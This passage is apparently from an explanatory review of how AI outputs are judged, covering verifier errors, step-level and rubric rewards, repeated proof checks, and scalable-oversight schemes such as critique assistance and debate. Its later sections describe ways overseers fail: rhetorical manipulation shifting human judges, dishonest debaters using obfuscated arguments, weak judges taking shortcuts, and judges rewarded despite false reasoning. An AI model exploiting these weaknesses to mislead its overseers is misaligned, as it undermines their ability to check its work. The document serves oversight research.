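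The checker's errors tend to affect a whole group at once. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between errors within groups of eight answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B. For those errors, the eight answers were as informative as about 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero where answers differed only in formatting, such as a percent sign, but ranged from 0.38 to 0.69 for answers with more structure, such as fractions, square roots and intervals.

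The damage from a checker's errors depends on which answers it wrongly rejects. If it rejects all eight answers to a question because it can't parse fractions, the model learns nothing from that question. If it rejects only the answers in one notation, the model learns to prefer another notation, even though both are correct.

### Verdicts on steps

Process supervision judges the steps of a solution instead of its final answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark the steps of mathematics solutions as right, wrong or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. They trained a model to predict these marks, then scored each solution by multiplying the model's probabilities that each step was correct.

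*Let's Verify Step by Step* trained a judge on labels for each step of a solution, then used its score to pick the best of many attempts (best-of-N), leaving the model that wrote the solutions unchanged. With 1,860 attempts per problem, the chosen solution was right 78.2% of the time. A judge trained only on whether final answers were right reached 72.4%, and taking the most common answer reached 69.6%.

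A step verdict shows where a solution fails but not why. For Answer C, it would mark the step that counts 67 multiples of 15 but would not include the reason, which is that 67 × 15 is more than 1,000. Scoring a solution by the product of its step probabilities also favours short solutions. Ten steps that each have a 98% chance of being right give a score of 0.82, while thirty such steps give 0.55.

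Marking steps by hand is expensive. Rahman and colleagues' 2025 method, described earlier, instead uses the majority vote of a model's own checks as labels.

### Critique for revision, ranking for reward

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used both critique and ranking to train a model to be harmless. They wrote a list of principles, the "constitution", instead of collecting human judgments of harmfulness.

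In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model reads two answers and chooses the one that better fits a principle. The developers train a reward model on these choices and on human rankings of helpfulness. The remaining steps are the same as in RLHF.

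The method never uses the critique as a reward or checks whether it is true. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but that the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. For the largest models, asking for a revision without a critique worked about as well. The critique is a means of improving the answer, so the method's success is little evidence that the models could explain what was wrong with the original.

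### Scores built from small verdicts

Most questions have no reference answer that a program can match. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Rubrics as Rewards*, in which a judge assesses answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria written for each question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give the usual formula:

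reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria that the answer meets) / (sum of the positive weights).

With the earlier rubric for the counting question, A gets 1, C gets 0.8 and B gets 0.4. Some criteria describe faults, such as dangerous advice, and have negative weights, so a bad answer can score below zero. This reward favours C over B although both are wrong, as a ranking would, but it also shows how much of the rubric each met.

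The reward is only as accurate as the verdicts on individual criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* finds that frontier models get these verdicts wrong in two main ways. They accept partial evidence as meeting a whole criterion, or they add requirements that the rubric doesn't contain, such as a specific wording. On programming tasks, GPT-5.4 often added requirements by treating optional conditions as compulsory.

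*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains the judge before using it. Several stronger models score each answer on each criterion, and the median becomes the target. The judge is rewarded for matching the targets in the right format, and for some criteria it also has to extract the correct value from the answer. Its written reasoning is not rewarded, so on the remaining criteria a judge can get the full reward even when its reasoning is false, as in the first version of DeepSeek's reward for proof judges.

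### Verdict first or critique first?

Rubric judges commonly write a critique before giving a verdict, on the assumption that reasoning first helps. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and the more capable GPT-OSS-20B. Each judge gave a verdict alone, after a critique, or before one. The researchers then used each judge's verdicts to train two small models, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the results on four tests, giving 16 comparisons in all.

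Giving the verdict first and the critique second produced the best or equal best model in 12 of the 16 comparisons. With the weaker judge, it did so in all eight comparisons and raised test scores by an average of 1.8 percentage points over critique first. With the stronger judge, it did so in four of eight, and the average gain was less than 0.1 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it.

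That explanation fits the comparison with critique first, but it doesn't explain why the verdict-first order also beat a verdict alone. A language model writes from left to right, so a critique written after the verdict can't change it, and the reward ignores the critique. The remaining difference must come from the wording of the instructions or from chance. With a larger model, verdict first beat critique first on three of four tests but scored 3.5 points lower on the fourth, which put it slightly behind on average.

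Zhang and colleagues also assessed the judgments themselves, using the majority vote of three stronger models as ground truth. Giving the verdict first was the most accurate order in five of eight settings. Judges marked criteria as met more often with this order than when they gave the critique first, so they correctly identified more of the met criteria but fewer of the unmet ones.

Critiques written after the verdict also supported it more often, in seven of eight settings. This is weak evidence that the reasons were better, because a critique written after the verdict only has to support it, and false reasons can do that too.

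More accurate judgments didn't always train better models. Models trained with judges that rated each criterion from 0 to 10, instead of giving a yes or no, did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 with GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its yes-or-no verdicts in every setting, though the two accuracy measures aren't quite comparable, since a rating loses credit for being one point off. Zhang and colleagues point to a plausible cause of the better training results. Ratings produced fewer ties, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer has the same reward.

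Ties can't be the whole explanation, though. In one setting, GPT-OSS-20B's bare verdicts gave 39% of the groups a uniform reward, compared with 6% when it wrote a critique first. Yet the model trained on the bare verdicts scored slightly higher on both medical tests.

The study also used judges to improve answers without any training. When a judge scored complete answers and kept the best, the average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with 4 attempts to 17.2 with 40. One round of revision based on the judge's feedback raised scores in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. In both cases the judge could consult the rubric that determined the final mark, which a judge in ordinary use wouldn't have.

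Scoring unfinished answers was less reliable, possibly because a good start is harder to recognise than a good finished answer. The judge rated partial answers at each step, and only the highest-rated ones continued. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, this reduced the average score from 55.1 to as low as 40.5, and the score stayed below 55.1 even with the largest search.

### Five checks for an olympiad proof

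*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system that combines several forms of judgment. The same model writes and judges proofs for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Stage | What the model does | Form of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | writes a proof | none |
| 2 | reviews and improves its proof | none stated separately |
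| 3 | writes a bug report | critique |
| 4 (optional) | reviews the report and deletes unfounded complaints | critique check |
| 5 | revises the proof and returns to stage 3 | none |
| 6 | accepts a proof that passes five checks, or gives up | verdict |

The bug report separates critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in justification. After a critical error, the judge skips every step that depends on it but still checks the independent parts of the proof. After a gap, it assumes the step is true and continues. The report can therefore cover several problems at once, which the writer needs for a revision.

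The writer may also disagree with a complaint, in which case the instructions encourage it to rewrite the passage more clearly, as a researcher might after a referee misunderstands part of a paper.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the system solved five of the six problems from 2025. In a separate evaluation by MathArena, the same models scored between 21% and 38% when each picked the best of its own 32 attempts. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checks, because the system also gives the model more time to reason and lets it correct its mistakes.

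Huang and Yang report that the judge seldom misses critical errors and that a few more runs would very likely catch any it does miss, but they didn't measure this. Suppose each of the five checks misses a real error 30% of the time and wrongly fails a correct proof 10% of the time. If the checks are independent, all five miss a real error with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, and a correct proof passes all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%.

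If half of the proofs are correct, 99.6% of those that pass all five such checks are correct. However, 41% of the correct proofs fail at least one check. This system sends them back for revision, which usually just takes extra time but can also damage a correct proof. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang et al., 2025) reports such damage in a similar system.

Their measurements also show that the illustrative rates are realistic. On 300 olympiad proofs, a single check by GPT-5-mini accepted 92% of the correct ones and, based on the published F1 score, about 32% of the flawed ones.

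Huang and colleagues then had the model check the whole proof, each half and each quarter, and rejected the proof if any of these checks found a flaw. This reduced the share of errors missed to 16%, but also lowered the share of correct proofs accepted to 86%. Three independent checks that each missed 32% of errors would together have missed only about 3%.

Huang and colleagues examined 20 apparent false rejections by GPT-5-mini and found that 10 identified critical errors the human graders had overlooked. They also examined 20 by the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 18 were nonsense. A rule that rejects a proof on a single objection therefore works much better with a judge that rarely invents objections.

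Majority voting among the checks hardly helped. This makes sense if a judge catches some errors only occasionally. An error that each independent check catches 20% of the time has a 67% chance of being caught at least once in five checks, but only a 6% chance of being caught by three or more.

### When the checks share a blind spot

The 0.24% figure assumes that the five runs miss errors independently, but runs of the same model are not independent. If the model cannot detect some errors, every run misses them. Han (2026) works out the effect of this correlation in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, a theoretical paper that also uses a miss rate of 30%. The table gives the share of errors that survive every check under three assumptions.

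| Number of checks | Independent checks | Correlation of 0.3 between checks | 30% of errors invisible, the rest always caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.9% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 30% |

A single check has the same error rate in all three columns, so that rate can't be used to tell which column applies. The columns differ once there are several checks, because the errors that survive one check and go on to the next are mostly ones the judge tends to miss. With a correlation of 0.3, five checks miss about 20 times as many errors as they would if they were independent.

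More checks can make selection worse. If correct proofs that nearly always pass are rarer than flawed ones that nearly always pass, a long series of checks removes correct proofs faster than flawed ones. In Han's model, this can happen even when a single check accepts correct proofs about twice as often as flawed ones.

Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, but experiments with real judges also suggest that some errors are much harder to notice than others. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) planted errors in a model's explanations of moral judgments. Human readers noticed 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the missing steps. Models also detected missing steps far less reliably than the other two kinds of error, so many missing steps may go unnoticed even when a person and a model both check.

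Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) report similar limits for mathematics in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. They collected 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Even with the complaints from eight runs combined, GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of the known errors. In 16 AI-written proofs that mathematicians had refereed, one run of GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors, and further runs found almost no others. These results cast some doubt on Huang and Yang's expectation that a few more runs will catch a missed error, although research mathematics may be harder to check than olympiad proofs.

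Changing how the model checked proofs helped more than repeating the same check. Barkallah and colleagues had the model rewrite each proof as short modules with explicit premises and conclusions, and then check the modules one at a time. This method found 66% of the errors in the refereed proofs in one run and 71% with more runs. There were only 24 errors, so the difference between 54% and 66% is about three errors.

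Another option is to use a different model for some of the checks, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially models that are accurate or come from the same developer. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the questions have four options and wrong answers are spread evenly, they would agree 33% of the time by chance.

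But models can differ more in which judgments they get wrong. In the study of rubric verdicts, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on programming tasks. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that the defects reported in two reviews overlapped by 52.2% when the same model wrote both, and by 37% to 46% when different models did. A second model therefore seems to add something, but this comparison covers only reported defects, and the danger in a proof is an error that neither reviewer reports.

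## Debate and assisted review: which judgment is left to the human

Huang and Yang's system decides by itself when a proof is finished, so nobody catches an error that all its checks miss. In other schemes, the final judge is a person or a weaker model that people trust, and stronger models find flaws for that judge to examine. These schemes address scalable oversight, the problem of supervising work that is too difficult or too plentiful for people to assess unaided.

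The schemes leave different judgments to the judge.

| Scheme | What the models do | What the judge decides | Form of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique assistance | list possible flaws in an answer | which flaws are real, then how good the answer is | critique check, then a verdict, ranking or score |
| Recursive reward modelling | help with the evaluation, after training on easier evaluations | how good the answer is, with this help | verdict, ranking or score |
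| Two-step debate | one writes an answer, another writes a critique | whether the critique is valid | critique check |
| Debate between two answers | each defends a different answer | which side wins | selection if one answer is right, otherwise ranking |
| Proposer–critic debate | one defends an answer, another agrees or disagrees | whether the answer is right | verdict |

In the counting example, a critic of Answer C might point out that 67 × 15 is more than 1,000. In two-step debate, the judge confirms the multiplication and rejects C. If the critic complains only about the handwriting, the judge dismisses the complaint and C passes, although nobody has shown that 466 is right. In a debate between B and C, the best the judge can do is pick C.

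Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (2018). People first train a model on a task they can judge, such as writing critiques. They then use it to help them judge a harder task, and train another model on those assisted judgments. If the critiques become too hard to judge, people can train assistants that criticise critiques. The scheme depends on each assistant's work being easier to judge than the task it helps with.

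### Critiques of critiques

Irving, Christiano and Amodei supported debate with an analogy from complexity theory in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), and Saunders and colleagues applied it to critiques in general. The analogy treats the person as a computer with limited time and the models as computers without that limit. Both groups use it to ask which questions the person can settle with the models' help.

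If a model learns a task by imitating people, they have to be able to do the task themselves. If it learns from their approval, they only have to recognise a good answer, much as a proposed solution to a problem in NP can be checked efficiently. Adding a critic reduces their work further. An answer counts as good if there is no critique of it that the human judge would accept, so the judge only has to recognise valid critiques. If critiques can be criticised too, a critique counts only if it has no valid rebuttal, and the judge only has to assess the rebuttals.

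Complexity theorists call this series of levels the polynomial hierarchy. Each layer of debate adds a level, and a debate with many turns corresponds to the class PSPACE, which contains the whole hierarchy.

The ladder works like the claim in chess that White can force a win, which means that White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another good move, and so on. With ten options at each of six turns, there are a million possible games, but if both players play perfectly, one game shows whether the claim is true. In the same way, a judge in a debate can follow a single line of argument because each debater chooses the objection that most damages the other's case.

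The analogy doesn't show that real, imperfect debaters will find the right objection. It also depends on the judge recognising a valid critique. Some questions may never break down into easier ones. In Saunders and colleagues' example, judging a plan to solve climate change raises complex economic questions, whose answers may require predictions about the effects of climate change.

### What AI critiques added in 2022

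Saunders and colleagues tested critique assistance by asking reviewers to list as many flaws as they could find in summaries of long passages. In the assisted condition, reviewers also saw up to eight critiques written by a model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. The model had also written some of the summaries. People had written the rest, and some of them had deliberately included a subtle flaw.

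Assisted reviewers found about 50% more flaws than unassisted reviewers and took about as long. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but assisted reviewers also found more major and critical ones. When reviewing the model's own summaries, reviewers found at least one flaw in 78% of cases with help and 54% without, and help lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Some of the extra flaws reviewers listed might have come from critiques that sounded right but were wrong, so the researchers had the writers of the misleading summaries check what the reviewers had found.

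| Misleading summaries | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Assistance helped reviewers find more of the planted flaws, but they still missed more than half. They also wrote more critiques overall, and since the share of valid ones hardly changed, invalid critiques rose to about 0.39 per summary, compared with 0.23 without assistance. All these summaries were deliberately flawed, so the results don't show how often an invalid critique would turn a reviewer against a sound summary.

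The team had first tried to help people compare answers, with less success. They took the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the truth and measured whether critiques brought one person's choices closer to it. Human critiques improved accuracy significantly. Model critiques improved it only slightly, and that improvement could have been chance, although comparisons became faster.

The reference judgments may have hidden part of the benefit. If a critique reveals a serious flaw that all five unassisted people missed, an assisted person who changes their choice because of it is marked wrong. But the same problem applied to human critiques, which still helped. Another possible reason is that ranking requires more than knowing the flaws. Someone who learns of three minor omissions in one summary and a factual error in the other still has to decide which is worse.

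### Judging an answer by its best critique

In two-step debate, the judge decides only whether the critique of an answer is valid, and accepts the answer if it isn't. Saunders and colleagues tested a simplified version, without a human judge, on pairs of summaries, one honest and one misleading. The model wrote several critiques of each summary, estimated how likely each critique was to be valid and helpful, and kept the highest estimate for each summary. The summary with the lower estimate won.

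The researchers compared the debate method with the model's direct estimate of whether each summary contained a flaw. Choosing from more critiques made the debate method more accurate, but it never matched the direct estimates, and its accuracy seemed to be levelling off below theirs.

The method may have failed partly because it treats all valid critiques alike. In one published sample, the model's critique is that "principals" should be "principles", and the model gives this a 73% chance of being valid and helpful. A human agreed that it was, but the misspelling doesn't affect whether the summary is misleading. The researchers expect a model trained to estimate how serious a flaw is to do better.

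The task also favoured direct verdicts, because people can judge summaries reasonably well and a model can learn verdicts from their labels. Critique checks should have a greater advantage on tasks where people's own verdicts are systematically wrong, but the experiment didn't include any such tasks.

Another of their tests suggests that critiques can become less reliable when there are more answers to choose from. The researchers extended their best-of-2 test of critiques to four and eight summaries. The results were noisy, but choosing from four consistently worked better than choosing from two, and choosing from eight may have worked worse than choosing from four. As with Rho and Lee's film reviews, a larger pool may contain more bad answers that pass the check.

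### Later studies with human judges

OpenAI later applied critique assistance to code with a model called CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024). According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), such critiques help people find flaws in programs written by models, but critics can also invent problems. The summary experiment showed the same trade-off.

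Studies of debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments from 2023 and 2024 by Michael, Khan, Kenton and their colleagues, with human and model judges. Judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent could have pointed out.

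In several of the studies, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the text too, so part of the gain may come from debaters retrieving evidence for the judge. Parrish and colleagues reported in two 2022 papers that one or two turns of debate didn't help people answer hard reading questions.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges answered 41.3% of questions correctly before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. This compares judges with their own earlier beliefs, so it doesn't show that they needed two opposing debaters rather than one good adviser. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the reported p-value for that increase is 1.0, so the data provide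 no statistical support for the claim.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested debate with model judges on tasks where the judge could see all the information and a program could determine whether an answer was correct. They used 976 programming contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

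In every format, a strong model called the proposer writes a solution and a weaker judge gives a verdict on it. The formats differ in what else the judge sees:

- In consultancy, the proposer also argues for its solution over two rounds.
- In debate, a critic says whether it agrees with the solution, and both models then argue over two rounds.
- Each format also has a short version without the later speeches. The judge sees only the solution in one case, and the solution with the critic's opening assessment in the other.

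The proposer chooses its own answer and the critic may agree with it, so neither has to defend a position it considers false. This makes consultancy a fairer baseline here than in studies that force the consultant to defend wrong answers.

The table shows how much debate improved on consultancy. The main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. The acceptance rates are approximate figures calculated from the published error counts, and the formats didn't always cover exactly the same answers.

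| Strong model and its judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy | Wrong answers accepted, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 | 61% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 | 49% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 | 70% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 38% | 43% |

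The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two differences aren't. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points, mainly because the judge did better with consultancy.

Debate helped only where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The gap between checking and producing doesn't explain this pattern, because the strong model was better at judging solutions than at writing correct ones in all five pairs. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic, debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points. The useful comparison for an overseer is therefore between the critic and the judge.

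The judge also has to check the critic's claims. In one example, a program had to build a tree of *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. For three points, the smallest possible total is 5, but the program attempted any total from 3 upwards. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases and one trivial case, and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the minimum, the judge constructed a test with three points and a total of 3, which exposed the error.

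In another example, a critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote in a table that the program had a special rule for 0. No such rule existed, and the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus sort the judges' reasoning into four kinds.

| Kind of reasoning | What the judge does | Where it was common |
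|---|---|---|
| Verification | does its own work, such as tracing the code or building a counterexample | 78–100% of correct verdicts in the three pairs that gained from debate |
| Shortcut | repeats a participant's claim as if that were a check | 92–100% of false acceptances by gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B |
| Frame inheritance | accepts the proposer's rule and checks the answer only against that rule | 89–100% of false acceptances on the puzzles |
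| Rationalisation | constructs a plausible argument for a wrong verdict | 67–100% of false rejections |

For gpt-oss-20B, adding a critic seems to have reduced checking. The judge verified the solution in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy and 31% after debate. No human has checked the labels behind these rates, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large.

Rebuttals added almost nothing. In the three successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they saw the full debate or only the critic's opening, so debate in these experiments was close to critique assistance with a single critique. In the complexity analogy, debate gets its power from further rounds, but tasks where one failing input decides the verdict may not need them.

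It is also unclear how much the judges contributed. In the three successful pairs, their error rates after debate were within 3 percentage points of the critic's. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, misjudged 8.3% of the answers, and its critic misjudged 9.1%. A developer who adopted the critic's verdicts would have done about as well. A separate judge is more valuable when the critic might be dishonest, but no critic in this study was instructed to mislead.

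### Rhetoric and human judges

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate manipulation in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each of their 369 participants read one debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The participant had to choose between the two, so the task was selection.

The researchers gave both debaters access to the same facts and told them not to invent any. In the manipulated debates, one side also used one of four techniques: setting an early impression and returning to it, arguing at greater length, using jargon, or including logical fallacies. The researchers applied each technique sometimes to the side that was right and sometimes to the side that was wrong, so they could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

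On average, the techniques shifted choices by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. The study therefore supports an effect of manipulation in general but does not show which technique works.

The size of the effect depends on how the researchers selected the debates. They first showed each manipulated debate to six language models, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Jargon that hadn't been selected this way might have less effect.

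The opponent also couldn't respond to the manipulation, such as an added fallacy, because the researchers rewrote only one side's speeches and kept the other side's from the original debate. Debate is supposed to work because an opponent exposes such tricks, so the experiment leaves out part of the defence it is meant to test.

The 88 participants who identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. This might mean that an opponent can weaken a trick by pointing it out. But participants answered the question about bias after choosing a suspect, so those who already disbelieved one side may have been more inclined to call it biased.

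The side accusing the real culprit had little advantage in these debates, even apart from the rhetoric. Participants chose the culprit 63% of the time when that side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the two groups were about equal in size, overall accuracy was about 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had made the choice difficult by pairing the culprit with the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story found most suspicious.

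Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between 63% and 41% to speaking order. But there were only four stories, and the order was fixed within each one. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the first pair may have been easier to solve.

The researchers suggest giving judges checklists that direct attention to evidence and logic. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who wrote explanations. This is a correlation, and nobody has tested whether telling people to focus on physical evidence would help.

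### Where debate can fail

In proposer–critic debate, the judge can reject an answer even when no correct one is on offer, but the critic may agree with a wrong answer. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, between 7% and 20% of all solutions were wrong but endorsed by the critic, so the judge heard both participants defend the same mistake. Requiring the critic to disagree would remove this false consensus, but the critic would then also have to attack correct solutions. The researchers prefer to let critics agree and to let judges conclude that neither participant has supported their position.

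The question itself may also be faulty. In the same team's earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, judges accepted 90% of the wrong solutions after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The team blamed ambiguous instructions and broken tests. In one task, the instructions implied a list of ten dates, but the tests required nine. Both debaters argued for ten and the judge agreed, so this counted as a false acceptance. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

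More fundamentally, a wrong argument may have no flaw that anyone can point to. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. A dishonest debater gives a long argument in which every step looks plausible. The honest debater has good reason to think that the conclusion is false, but can't find the faulty step. The dishonest debater may not know where it is either, so questioning them doesn't help.

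If an argument has 100 steps and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of being sound. The judge should doubt the conclusion, but a critic who challenges any particular step will probably be wrong. The judge also can't reject every long argument, because some true conclusions require one.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, a new set of rules that Elasky and colleagues describe as an attempt to reduce the risk from arguments that are persuasive but hard to evaluate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes other formal protocols in which an algorithm does most of the checking and needs only a few human judgments to catch a wrong claim. The guarantees of these protocols are mathematical, so they apply to real debates only as far as people and models satisfy the assumptions.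 The programming and puzzle experiments don't test the risk from hard-to-evaluate arguments, because a wrong program fails on a particular input and a wrong grid has particular wrong squares.

A judge may also accept a false critique of a sound answer. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers may be unable to tell such a critique from a good critique of a poor answer. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics objected to correct solutions in 3% to 11% of all programming cases, but in less than 2% of puzzle cases. The researchers suggest that a false claim about a puzzle is easy to test against the examples, while a false account of what a program does can convince a judge who doesn't run it.

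One critic traced a correct program step by step but skipped a line that updates a counter, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing line, and the critic repeated the same trace. In principle, a critique of the critique should help here, because the judge only has to look at one line. The judge could also settle the dispute by running the program, but there is usually no such test for a summary or a policy proposal.
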